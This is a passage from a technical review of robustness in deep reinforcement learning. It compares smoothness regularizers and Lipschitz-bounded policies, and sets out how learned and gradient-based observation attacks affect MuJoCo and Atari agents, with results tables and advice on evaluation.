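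The result covers only states that share a next state. If each state had a single possible predecessor, u and v would always be the same and L_S would be 0 however jagged the policy was. Ahn and colleagues assume that nearby states often lead to the same next states, and they report that their experiments confirm the effect. The inequality also limits only an average, so an attacker can look for individual cases that exceed the limit.

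The table gives the clean return for PPO agents, with the smoothness score in brackets. LipsNet++ is a network design that limits the policy's Lipschitz constant.

| Method | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1,411 (1.464) | 2,658 (1.162) | 3,510 (1.682) |
| CAPS | 1,873 (1.222) | 2,440 (0.471) | 3,626 (0.505) |
| L2C2 | 1,262 (1.515) | 2,704 (1.502) | 3,342 (1.744) |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,354 (1.180) | 3,309 (0.578) | 3,384 (0.626) |
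| ASAP | 2,807 (1.111) | 2,780 (0.441) | 3,754 (0.490) |
| LipsNet++ | 2,297 (0.266) | 1,878 (0.543) | 2,344 (0.993) |
| CATS | 2,973 (0.127) | 3,002 (0.222) | 4,071 (0.407) |

On Ant, CATS doubled PPO's return and cut its smoothness score by 91%. Across five tasks with both PPO and SAC, CATS had the lowest smoothness score in nine of ten cases. The exception was LunarLander with PPO, where LipsNet++ had a lower score but also a much lower return.

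The doubled return reflects the weak PPO baseline as much as it reflects CATS. In the same study, plain SAC reached 3,656 on Ant, and CATS improved SAC's return by only 16%. PPO's return of 1,411 is also far below the 3,735 that Mysore and colleagues reported for plain PPO. The smoothness scores in the two papers can't be compared. Plain PPO scores 1.464 on Ant in one and 0.00609 in the other, probably because the researchers scaled the amplitudes differently.

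CATS uses a rising weight and drops CAPS's spatial term, so the table can't show which change helped more. Ahn and colleagues also report that CATS reduced oscillation with noisy observations and on a physical robot. They conclude that the temporal term is sufficient on its own in the tasks they tested. In CAPS's drone flights, however, control was seven times as rough without the spatial term. Those agents trained with a constant weight, so repeating the flights with a rising one would help settle whether the temporal term is enough.

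### Noise tests and attack tests

Shen and colleagues tested SR²L with perturbations from a gradient search, though that search may have been weak. The papers that introduced CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP include no test against an optimized attacker, and L2C2-v2 was tested only with Gaussian noise and abrupt commands. Ahn and colleagues outline experiments on CATS with clean observations, noisy observations and a real robot, but mention no attacker. Kobayashi suggested in 2022 that L2C2 could choose its neighbors adversarially, as SA-PPO does, but L2C2-v2 still draws them at random.

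Good performance under random noise is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker. On Ant, with 111 coordinates, an attacker can, to first order, move the action up to 10.5 times as far as Gaussian noise of the same scale. A low smoothness score is even weaker evidence, since it measures only how the action changes along the robot's actual path.

Suppose a robot has a sensor for the weight of its load, which stays constant throughout each episode. A policy could be highly sensitive to this reading and still have a perfect smoothness score and no temporal penalty. An attacker could then cause large changes in the robot's actions just by changing the reading.

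## Policies with a limited Lipschitz constant

A penalty on changes in the policy's output within a ball around each state needs a new search or relaxation for every state in a batch, and it covers only the states that training visits. A limit on the policy's Lipschitz constant avoids both problems. If the constant is K, an error of size ε in the observation moves the action by at most Kε, in every state and for every ε. It is hard to impose such a limit on a neural network without making the policy too unresponsive for its task.

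### The ball penalty for small errors

When ε is so small that the policy's slope hardly changes inside the ball, the ball penalty is itself a penalty on the gradient. For one action with mean μ, moving the observation from s to s + d changes the action by about ∇μ(s)·d. Each coordinate of d can lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The attacker does best with +ε where the derivative is positive and −ε where it is negative, so

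max { |μ(ŝ) − μ(s)| : ŝ ∈ B(s) } ≈ ε Σᵢ |∂μ/∂sᵢ| = ε ‖∇μ(s)‖₁.

Suppose a torque rises by 2 for each unit of one sensor reading and falls by 1 for each unit of another. With ε = 0.05, the attacker raises the first reading and lowers the second by 0.05 each, which adds 0.15 to the torque. If the attacker were limited to a Euclidean ball of the same radius, the largest change would be ε times the gradient's Euclidean length, or about 0.11.

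When a policy outputs several actions, their gradients form the rows of its Jacobian matrix. The Jacobian's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change in the observation. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest value of this norm over all states.

### The product of the layers' norms

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. ReLU and tanh never increase the distance between two inputs, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which sets this bound to 1. Multiplying the output by K then gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most K.

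The bound can be loose even with two layers. An example is f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), the function that IBP could not show to be flat between 0 and 0.5. The weights are 1 and 1 in the first layer and 1 and −1 in the second, so each layer has a norm of √2 and the product is 2. But the slope of f is 1 between −1 and 0 and zero everywhere else, so its global constant is 1, and its local constant between 0 and 0.5 is 0. Feeding the output into a second copy of f gives 1 for every x, yet the product of the norms rises to 4. The product equals the true constant only if each layer stretches most in the direction in which the previous layer did.

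Spectral normalization would therefore flatten this function even though its Lipschitz constant is already at most 1. The limit also applies to Euclidean distance, whereas the usual attacker can change every coordinate of the observation by up to ε. Humanoid has more coordinates than Hopper, so the same ε lets the attacker move the observation a greater Euclidean distance, and a constant of 1 allows a much larger change of action.

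Tighter bounds take more computation. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) uses semidefinite programming and the known range of an activation function's slope. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) computes a series of increasingly tight upper bounds, and notes that lower bounds and heuristic estimates can't certify anything. A third option is to build the network from layers whose exact Lipschitz constant the designer chooses in advance, as *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) does for robot control.

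Spectral normalization adds little computation to training, which has to track each layer's largest stretch factor. Kwak and Hwang list it among the methods that slow the policy at run time, but one can normalize the weights once after training and then run an ordinary network. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, found that spectral normalization performed about as well as a gradient penalty on a humanoid robot and used less GPU memory.

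*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) provides some evidence that such policies are also robust to attacks. The paper uses PPO to train networks whose design guarantees a Lipschitz bound. On a pendulum task and on Pong, policies with small bounds withstood disturbances, random noise and targeted attacks significantly better than unconstrained ones.

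### LipsNet and LipsNet++

Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, rescale the network's output instead of its weights. If g is an ordinary network and J(s) its Jacobian at s, the policy is essentially

π(s) = K(s) · g(s) / ‖J(s)‖.

Where J is constant, dividing by its norm gives a function with a slope of at most 1, and K(s) then sets the slope. K is a single learned number in the global version, while a second network computes it from the observation in the local version. An extra term in the loss pushes K down, so the policy stays steep only where a steep slope earns enough reward. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* uses the same rescaling with a learned local constant for walking robots.

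The formula doesn't strictly enforce its limit when J changes. Let g(x) = 1 + x + ReLU(x), whose slope is 1 below zero and 2 above it, and let K = 1. The rescaled output is 1 just below zero and 0.5 just above it, so it jumps even though g is continuous. A smooth activation function turns the jump into a short, steep stretch. An attacker who can find such places can move the action by more than Kε.

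The main drawback of LipsNet is that the robot has to compute a Jacobian at run time for every action it takes. Standard automatic differentiation needs one backward pass for each motor, or 17 for Humanoid. Kobayashi and Yamanaka consider such networks poorly suited to real-time control, particularly on small onboard computers.

LipsNet++, a 2025 successor to LipsNet, filters the observations in the frequency domain to remove noise and passes the result to a controller network. The training loss penalizes the norm of the controller's Jacobian, which encourages a small Lipschitz constant but doesn't enforce one. LipsNet++ computes the Jacobian only during training, so at run time it needs only the filter and the controller.

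Ahn and colleagues tested it against plain PPO and SAC with random errors in each observation. The size of the noise is a fraction of each coordinate's standard deviation, and the table gives the average return on Walker2d:

| Noise | PPO | PPO + LipsNet++ | SAC | SAC + LipsNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,510 | 2,344 | 4,189 | 4,419 |
| 0.2 | 3,301 | 2,521 | 4,032 | 4,430 |
| 0.4 | 1,940 | 2,289 | 3,427 | 3,837 |
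| 0.5 | 1,652 | 2,109 | 2,902 | 3,692 |

With PPO, LipsNet++ lowers the return without noise by a third and beats a plain network only when the noise is strong. On Hopper, it did not beat the plain network at any noise level. At 0.5, PPO scored 1,343 with a plain network and 1,228 with LipsNet++. With SAC on Walker2d, LipsNet++ beat the plain network at every noise level, and at 0.5 it had the highest return of all the methods in the study.

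Poor tuning could explain part of the difference between PPO and SAC. Ahn and colleagues tried eight settings of LipsNet++, all taken from a different set of tasks, and chose the smoothest one that roughly preserved the plain agent's return. If none did, as apparently happened on Walker2d with PPO, they chose the one with the highest return. Training with CATS took 19.8% longer than training with plain PPO, and training with the other five methods, including LipsNet++, took between 28.6% and 83.5% longer.

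### A gradient penalty for humanoid robots

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, wanted to replace the smoothness rewards and filters that engineers otherwise have to tune for each robot. Their method, LCP, starts from a strict constraint: the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the observation must have a length of at most K for every state and action. Checking all states is intractable, so they replace the maximum with an average over recorded steps and turn the constraint into a penalty with a fixed weight λ. The agent then maximizes

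return − λ · average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖₂².

This objective no longer contains K, so an LCP policy has no known Lipschitz constant, despite the method's name. A Gaussian policy could satisfy the strict constraint for every action a only if it ignored its observations. For one action, the gradient of the log-probability is (a − μ)/σ² times the gradient of μ, and this product otherwise grows without limit as a moves away from the mean μ.

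The averaged penalty does make sense. If the variances don't depend on the state, averaging over the policy's own actions gives

Σⱼ ‖∇μⱼ(s)‖₂² / σⱼ².

This quantity times ε²/2 is the average KL divergence that small Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε causes in the policy. LCP's penalty is therefore close to SA-PPO's, but with a random neighbor instead of the worst one. It has the same weakness against an attacker as CAPS's spatial term.

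Chen and colleagues trained walking controllers with PPO for four humanoid robots and ran them on the real machines without further training. In simulation, with three random seeds and λ = 0.002, they measured the following, where jitter is the third derivative of the actions over time:

| Smoothing method | Action jitter | Energy | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.19 | 42.68 | 28.87 |
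| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 32.83 | 24.98 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 25.92 | 26.56 |
| LCP | 3.21 | 24.57 | 26.03 |

LCP cut jitter by 92% and energy use by 42%, but also reduced return by 10%. Its return is slightly below that of smoothness rewards, but the difference is smaller than the variation between LCP runs. This comparison is a better test of smoothness rewards against a loss penalty than the drone flights with CAPS and Neuroflight, because the agents learned the same task with the same algorithm. LCP also has only one weight to tune. Halving it raised jitter only to 3.69, while much larger values slowed learning.

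Kobayashi and Yamanaka got worse results. In their tests with noisy observations, LCP made a double pendulum jitter with one algorithm and didn't reliably smooth behavior in the other tasks. They attribute this to its focus on an infinitely small neighborhood, since the gradient at s contains no information about what happens a short distance away. But a weak penalty could also produce this failure, and they had to lower λ to 10⁻⁵, a two-hundredth of the original weight, for training to run smoothly on the pendulum.

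LCP adds no computation at run time, but training takes more time and memory because the program has to differentiate a gradient. Roboticists still use LCP's penalty despite this overhead. *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, adds it to PPO.

### From the constant to the lost return

A limit on the action is useful as a guarantee only if it also limits the loss of return. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, proved such a result a year before Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 5. If the total variation distance between the policy's action distributions at two states is at most L times the distance between the states, an attacker with radius ε can lower the value by at most

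2Lε (R_max + γV_max)/(1−γ),

where V_max is the largest absolute value of any state without an attack. Since V_max is at most R_max/(1−γ), this is never more than 2R_max Lε/(1−γ)². So the 2019 bound already implies the corrected constant for Theorem 5, and it is tighter when the policy's values are small.

Russo and Proutiere argue that DDPG tends to produce smooth policies, and in their experiments DDPG agents resisted attacks better. But a continuous policy can still be very steep, and plain DDPG did badly under attack on Ant.

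A DQN agent's choice of action switches abruptly, so no finite L exists unless the agent always takes the same action, and the limit has to apply to the Q-values instead. If each Q-value changes by at most Kε in the ball, the gap between two of them changes by at most 2Kε, so the preferred action stays the same if its Q-value leads every other by more than 2Kε. In the Pong frame where the Q-value of "up" exceeds that of "stay" by 0.2, K would have to be below 25.5 to certify the action at ε = 1/255. Checking this takes one ordinary pass through the network, but a loose estimate of K would leave many actions uncertified even though they cannot change within the ball.

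### The behavior-cloning certificate

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, apply this idea to behavior cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions without seeing any rewards. They prove that the largest drop in value under attack is at most αLε, where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant. With rewards between 0 and R_max, the multiplier is

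- α = R_max/(1−γ)² for a stochastic policy, and
- α = [L_r + γR_max L_P/(1−γ)]/(1−γ) for a deterministic one.

The first is the corrected Theorem 5 again, halved because no reward is negative. The second avoids the problem that two different deterministic actions always have a total variation distance of 1, but it assumes that a small change in the state or action changes the reward by at most L_r times the size of the change, and the distribution of the next state by at most L_P times that size in total variation. The theorem as printed seems to allow the policy's local constant at any single state, but the proof requires the largest local constant. The global constant is at least as large, so it can be used instead.

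To control L, Wu and colleagues give each layer a learned limit on its norm and penalize the product of these limits when it exceeds a target. They call the network LipsNet too, although it has no Jacobian and so avoids the run-time cost of Song and colleagues' version. They tested each cloned policy against random noise, a network trained to maximize the change in action, and robust Sarsa. The table shows the clean return followed by the lowest average return under these attacks:

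| Task | ε | Target constant | Plain cloning | Limited constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.03 | 50 | 3,340 → 889 | 3,330 → 1,094 |
| Walker2d | 0.03 | 30 | 4,378 → 1,394 | 4,370 → 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 0.03 | 5 | 5,399 → 2,348 | 5,313 → 3,548 |
| CartPole | 0.10 | 10 | 483 → 186 | 473 → 207 |

Limiting the policy's Lipschitz constant barely reduced clean return and helped most on Walker2d and Humanoid. Cloning with SR²L's penalty did no better than plain cloning under the worst attack, but Wu and colleagues used a single weight for that penalty, while they chose a different target Lipschitz constant for each task.

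The certificate is far too loose to explain these gains. The easiest case to check is CartPole, where a stochastic policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns one point per step. Wu and colleagues' formula for such policies bounds the total variation distance by 2Lε, which is 2 for L = 10 and ε = 0.1, although the distance can't exceed 1. If γ is 0.99, α is 10,000 and the certificate allows a loss of 20,000, but the largest possible discounted return is 100. The measured drop from 473 steps to 207 corresponds to a loss of about 12 discounted points.

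For two actions, one can tighten the distance bound from 2Lε to Lε/2, but the certificate still allows a loss of 5,000. It rules out losing the entire return only if L is below 0.2. The policy could then hardly balance the pole, because tilting the pole by 0.2 radians, which is nearly enough to end the episode, would change the probability of a push to the left by at most two percentage points.

The certificate gives no finite bound for the three robot tasks. MuJoCo is deterministic, so two slightly different torques usually lead to two different next states. The total variation distance between the next-state distributions is then 1, however similar the torques are, which makes L_P infinite.

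### Global and local limits

A single Lipschitz constant for all states must be large enough for the sharpest response the task requires. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s². Its policy receives the distance ahead and sets the braking between 0 and 1. The sensor has a range of 28 m, reads 28 m when the road is clear, and has errors of up to 0.5 m. The policy must therefore keep the brakes off for readings above 27.5 m, or sensor error could trigger them on an empty road.

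At full strength, the brakes stop the car in 20²/(2·8) = 25 m. With a constant of K per meter, the policy needs at least 1/K meters to go from no braking to full braking, and this adds half that distance to the total:

| K per meter | Distance to full braking | Correct readings | Readings 0.5 m too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | stops after 26 m | stops after 26.5 m |
| 0.25 | 4 m | stops after 27.5 m | stops after 28 m |
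| 0.1 | 10 m | hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s | hits the obstacle at 6.9 m/s |

With K = 0.1, a sensor error can change the braking by at most 0.05, but the car crashes even when every reading is correct. With K = 1, an error can change the braking by 0.5, but the car still stops in time because the attacker can delay the braking by only half a meter. A large Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't imply that a policy is fragile, as Wu and colleagues also point out.

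However, a global limit of 1 would also allow the policy to react just as steeply on an empty road, where this is unnecessary. A local limit can be close to zero there and large only between 27.5 and 26.5 m. The limit can also depend on direction. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) criticizes LCP for using one number for the whole robot. It derives a limit on the Jacobian that varies with the state from how stiffly the robot may resist a push in each direction. In the paper's experiments, this made walking more stable and reduced oscillation and energy use.

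Ahn and colleagues' results also suggest that limiting the policy in every direction reduces return more than necessary. On Hopper, CATS and LipsNet++ agents reacted about equally strongly to noise, but the CATS agents earned higher returns. When Ahn and colleagues increased the penalties to compare the methods at equal smoothness, agents trained with CAPS's temporal term alone kept much more return than LipsNet++ agents. That term limits the policy only in the direction in which the robot actually moves.

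A local limit makes it harder to guarantee a bound on an attack's effect. At 27.6 m, the car's policy with K = 1 has a slope of zero, so LCP's penalty there would be zero. But a reading 0.5 m too low makes the car brake at 40% strength. To rule out such changes, a local limit has to hold throughout the ball around each observation, and verifying that requires a relaxation or another bound over the whole ball.

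## How regularized agents fare against stronger attacks

An agent's return under attack depends on the attacker, so a measured return is only an upper limit on the agent's worst-case return, apart from chance differences between episodes. In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran on Hopper in 2020, SA-PPO's return ranged from 1,403 to 3,666 points, depending on the attack.

### What each attack looks for

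The random noise attack picks a false observation from the ball without searching for a harmful one. It serves as a baseline, since an attack that does search should do more damage.

A critic-guided attack uses an estimate of the agent's Q-values to find the observation that triggers the worst action:

min { Q(s, π(ŝ)) : ŝ ∈ B(s) }.

The true state s has to stay in the first position because the robot is still at s whatever it observes. An earlier version of this attack put the false observation in both positions, and Zhang and colleagues found that correcting this made the attack more successful. PPO learns only the value function V, so for PPO agents they minimized V(ŝ) instead. This finds an observation to which the agent assigns a low value, but that observation doesn't necessarily cause a bad action. For example, a robot may just step more carefully when a false observation indicates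 that it is about to fall.

The Maximal Action Difference (MAD) attack perturbs the observation to change the agent's action distribution as much as possible, without using value estimates. For a Gaussian policy, it maximizes the squared shift of the mean action, scaled by the variances. SA-PPO's penalty is half this quantity.

Robust Sarsa trains its own Q-function on data collected by running the fixed agent. The Sarsa update moves each estimate toward r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually took next. A second loss term penalizes estimates that change sharply when the action changes slightly. Without this term, the search could end at a torque whose estimated value is very low only because the estimate is wrong. The attack then uses these Q-values in the formula above.

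The table gives the returns on Hopper in 2020:

| Attack | Plain PPO | SA-PPO (SGLD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 3,523 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 3,080 |
| Critic-guided | 1,799 | 3,666 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 2,997 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 1,403 |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD together | 734 | 1,415 |

MAD reduces plain PPO's return by 52% but SA-PPO's by only 15%, hardly more than random noise does. On Humanoid, SA-PPO keeps 6,586 of its 6,624 points under MAD. This is expected because SA-PPO's training has already reduced the quantity that MAD tries to increase. SA-PPO loses far more under Robust Sarsa, so testing with MAD alone would make the problem look nearly solved.

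MAD also uses SGLD to search the ball. If the evaluation code shares the noise error that Andam and colleagues found in the training code, the attack was weaker than its formula suggests.

### Learning the worst attack

These attacks all choose false observations one step at a time. Suppose a robot at a junction can go straight (Q-value 100), turn left (98) or turn right (99), and an attacker can cause any of the three. The left turn is a short detour. The right turn leads along a ledge that the robot can walk safely unless it gets one more false reading, which would make it fall and lose 80 points. Robust Sarsa makes the robot turn left, because its Q-values are for an agent that isn't attacked later. An attacker that plans ahead makes the robot turn right and then attacks again on the ledge.

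Reinforcement learning can find such plans because, from the attacker's side, a fixed agent is just part of the environment. In state s the attacker shows ŝ, the agent draws an action from π(·|ŝ), and the environment moves to s′ with probability

Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a).

This probability depends only on the current state and the attacker's choice, as an ordinary MDP requires, so a single attacker is the strongest from every state. If the agent has a memory, the state must include that memory's contents.

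*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* turned this into a practical attack. A second network, trained with PPO to lower the agent's return, receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, with each coordinate clipped to ±ε. The attacker must be able to run the agent but does not need gradients from its network. Robust Sarsa could stop plain PPO agents on Ant and HalfCheetah from moving forward, while the learned attacker made them run in the wrong direction and collect negative rewards.

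The paper also gives an example in which the agent has no neural network. The agent crosses a grid toward a target, and the attacker can report a neighboring cell instead of the agent's true one. Without an attacker, the optimal policy always reaches the target, but the learned attacker repeatedly steers that policy into a trap. Smoothing the policy isn't an easy fix, because the best action differs between neighboring cells here. A policy with memory, using only eight internal states, earned close to the full reward against the same attacker, though a new attacker trained against that policy might do better.

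On Ant, the learned attacker has to choose 111 numbers at every step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, reduced this problem with an attack called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director). Its director, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses only the action to push the agent toward, which for Ant means eight torques. Its actor then uses the gradients of the agent's network to search the ball for an observation that brings the agent as close as possible to that action. For finite tasks, they prove that the best director produces the strongest possible attack if the actor's search is exact, but in practice both the director and the search are imperfect.

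### SA-PPO against learned attackers

Sun and colleagues call the 2021 attack SA-RL. Their tests used ε = 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two tasks:

| Task | Agent | Clean | Random | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
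| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

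On Walker2d, SA-PPO scores almost 2,500 points more than plain PPO under Robust Sarsa but only 238 more under PA-AD. On Ant, it appears to lose a fifth of its clean return under Robust Sarsa, but PA-AD drives its return below zero. SA-PPO keeps most of its return against every attacker only on HalfCheetah, where the worst attack leaves it with 69%.

PA-AD isn't always the strongest attack, despite the proof of its optimality. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL lowers plain PPO's return more than PA-AD does. The lowest return under several attacks is therefore a better measure of robustness than the return under the newest attack.

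RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO were more robust in the comparison by Liang and colleagues, which used the same radii and included both learned attackers. But RADIAL's advantage over SA-PPO also shrinks as the attacks get stronger. On Walker2d, Oikarinen and colleagues measured a lead of about 1,200 points under MAD. Liang and colleagues measured a lead of about 350 points under the strongest attack, though they tested different agents and used a smaller radius.

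In a 2026 retest with learned attackers, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou found that WocaR with the SA-PPO penalty did much better on Walker2d than WocaR's developers had reported, but kept less than half of the return reported in 2022 on Hopper. All eight methods in the retest remained vulnerable on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where none kept a return above 1,500 points.

### Learned attackers on Atari

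Learning to attack a game directly is much harder, because the attacker has to produce a whole image at each step. In Pong, Sun and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a twentieth of one brightness step. SA-RL learned almost nothing and left a plain DQN agent with 20 of its 21 points, while PA-AD reduced its score to −21. An 8-bit image can't represent such small changes, so a real attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the program rescales the image.

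Liang and colleagues attacked the more robust DQN agents with a radius of 3/255, three times the radius that the SA-DQN and RADIAL papers used for training. Their tests included MinBest, which lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action:

| Agent | Pong: clean | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD | BankHeist: clean | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −9.7 | −19.0 | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
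| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 19.7 | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

All three defenses look almost perfect under PGD, but PA-AD cuts the BankHeist return of SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN by more than half. Against plain DQN, PGD is the stronger attack in both games. The PGD results for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN on BankHeist are identical, including their standard deviations, so one of them may be a copying error.

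### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a measure for discrete actions that needs no attacker. At each step, a program computes upper and lower bounds on every action's Q-value over the ball, then lists the actions that an attacker might be able to cause. An action is listed if its upper bound is at least as large as every action's lower bound. The agent takes the listed action with the lowest Q-value at the true state, and the total reward at the end of the episode is the Greedy Worst-Case Reward. Computing it takes a single pass through the episode, whereas an exhaustive search would have to follow every combination of listed actions.

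This reward can be higher than the true worst case because the program looks only one step ahead. At the junction in the earlier example, it would take the detour on the left, which has the lowest Q-value, and miss the ledge on the right. To check how often this happens, Oikarinen and colleagues compared the greedy measure with an exhaustive search on a small part of Freeway, in which the agent had to earn its first point within 80 frames. The two methods gave the same result at three of the five radii tested. At the other two, they matched in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy measure was too high in the remaining three. This test wouldn't reveal bad outcomes that take more than 80 frames to develop.

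Loose bounds cause the opposite error, since the list may include actions that no observation in the ball can trigger. For SA-DQN on RoadRunner with a radius of 1/255, the return under PGD was 44,300 and the Greedy Worst-Case Reward was 0. This could mean that PGD missed a far more damaging attack, or that the calculation included actions no attacker could cause. RADIAL-DQN's Greedy Worst-Case Reward was 45,770. Yet in Liang and colleagues' tests at 3/255, SA-DQN scored more than four times as many points as RADIAL-DQN against a learned attacker. The radius was different, and the agents may have been too, but a high Greedy Worst-Case Reward at one radius is weak evidence of robustness at a larger one.

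Greedy Worst-Case Reward can still reveal that an agent is vulnerable when a small PGD attack barely affects it. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested an undefended agent trained with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an older relative of PPO. In BankHeist, it kept 1,103 of its 1,109 points under PGD at 1/255, but its Greedy Worst-Case Reward was 0.5. At 5/255, PGD reduced its return to 115.

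### Brightness, blur and rotation

A camera may become brighter, go out of focus or tilt without any attacker. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applied such changes to Atari images without using any information about the agent's network. The tests covered SA-DDQN, which is SA-DQN built on a variant called Double DQN, as well as RADIAL and plain agents. The table gives the share of the possible score that each agent lost, where 1 means that it fell to the game's minimum:

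| Change | BankHeist: plain | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: plain | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These attack strengths come from a test in which they ruined the plain agents, so the other agents could not do much worse than the plain ones. In BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees ruined all three agents. The one large difference favors the defense, since blur hardly affected SA-DDQN there.

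Korkmaz bases the case against robust training on a second test, which varied the strength of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Across a wide range of strengths, the robustly trained agents lost more performance than the plain ones. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made a robustly trained agent's performance collapse, while the plain agent played almost as well as before. Korkmaz concludes that resistance to small pixel-by-pixel perturbations can make agents more vulnerable to other changes that people would barely notice, and that researchers should reconsider what they mean by robustness.

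These changes lie outside the ball used in training, where SA-DQN and RADIAL have no guarantees. Korkmaz's settings go as low as −275, which suggests a brightness scale from 0 to 255. On that scale, adding 3.1 moves every pixel about three times as far as the ball allows. Oikarinen and colleagues had already named this as a limitation of RADIAL and suggested extending the method to rotations and brightness changes.

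This reply defends the guarantee but doesn't explain why the plain agent did better. If the defense simply gave no help outside its ball, both agents should have lost about equally. Korkmaz suggests that robust training protects against fine-grained, high-frequency changes and makes agents more sensitive to other changes. SA-DDQN's resistance to blur in BankHeist fits this idea, because blur removes fine detail, but RADIAL lost almost everything under the same blur. For a robot with a camera and no attacker, a change in the light is much more likely than a worst-case pattern of one-step pixel errors, so Korkmaz's test may be more relevant.

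### Testing a robust agent

Training runs vary so much that a fair comparison needs many of them and a rule for choosing which agent to report. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* trained 21 agents per method, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness. This avoids reporting a lucky or failed run, but which agent is the median depends on the attacks. Sun and colleagues probably attacked the same SA-PPO agents, since their results match that paper's wherever the two overlap. If so, the return of −1,296 on Ant comes from a single agent that had median robustness under the older attacks but may not under PA-AD.

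Learned attackers also vary from run to run, and some fail to learn anything, as SA-RL did in Pong. Researchers therefore train many attackers and report the lowest return. With enough attackers, chance alone lowers this figure. If a hundred attackers are equally strong, and each score is the mean of 50 episodes whose returns have a standard deviation of 800, the lowest score will be about 280 points below the true value. Running the attacker with the lowest score again on new episodes removes this error.

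An evaluation should include attacks that the defense didn't train against. Oikarinen and colleagues point to work on image classifiers in which stronger attacks broke 13 published defenses. For SA-PPO, this means using an attack that tries to lower the return rather than change the action as much as possible. Agents trained against a learned attacker should also be tested against other attacks. Sun and colleagues trained a Hopper agent against PA-AD, and it scored 2,521 points under that attack but only 1,529 under SA-RL.

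A gradient attack can also fail because the network's gradients are misleading, a problem called gradient masking. If the policy is flat close to s and changes abruptly farther out in the ball, a search that starts near s gets no useful direction, even though harmful observations exist. One warning sign is a directed attack that does less damage than random noise. The critic-guided attack on SA-PPO in the first table shows this sign, since it left the agent with a higher return than no attack. For PPO, the poorly chosen objective V(ŝ) is probably the cause, but the result is not evidence for or against robustness.

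Enlarging the perturbation ball is another way to check whether an attack finds the worst case. The worst-case return can't rise as the radius ε grows, because the attacker can still choose any observation from the smaller ball. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, however, SA-PPO's return on Walker2d under the MAD attack rose from 3,264 at ε = 0.075 to 3,652 at ε = 0.15. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't show that the agent withstands the larger radius. SA-RL is a useful further test because it doesn't rely on the agent's gradients.

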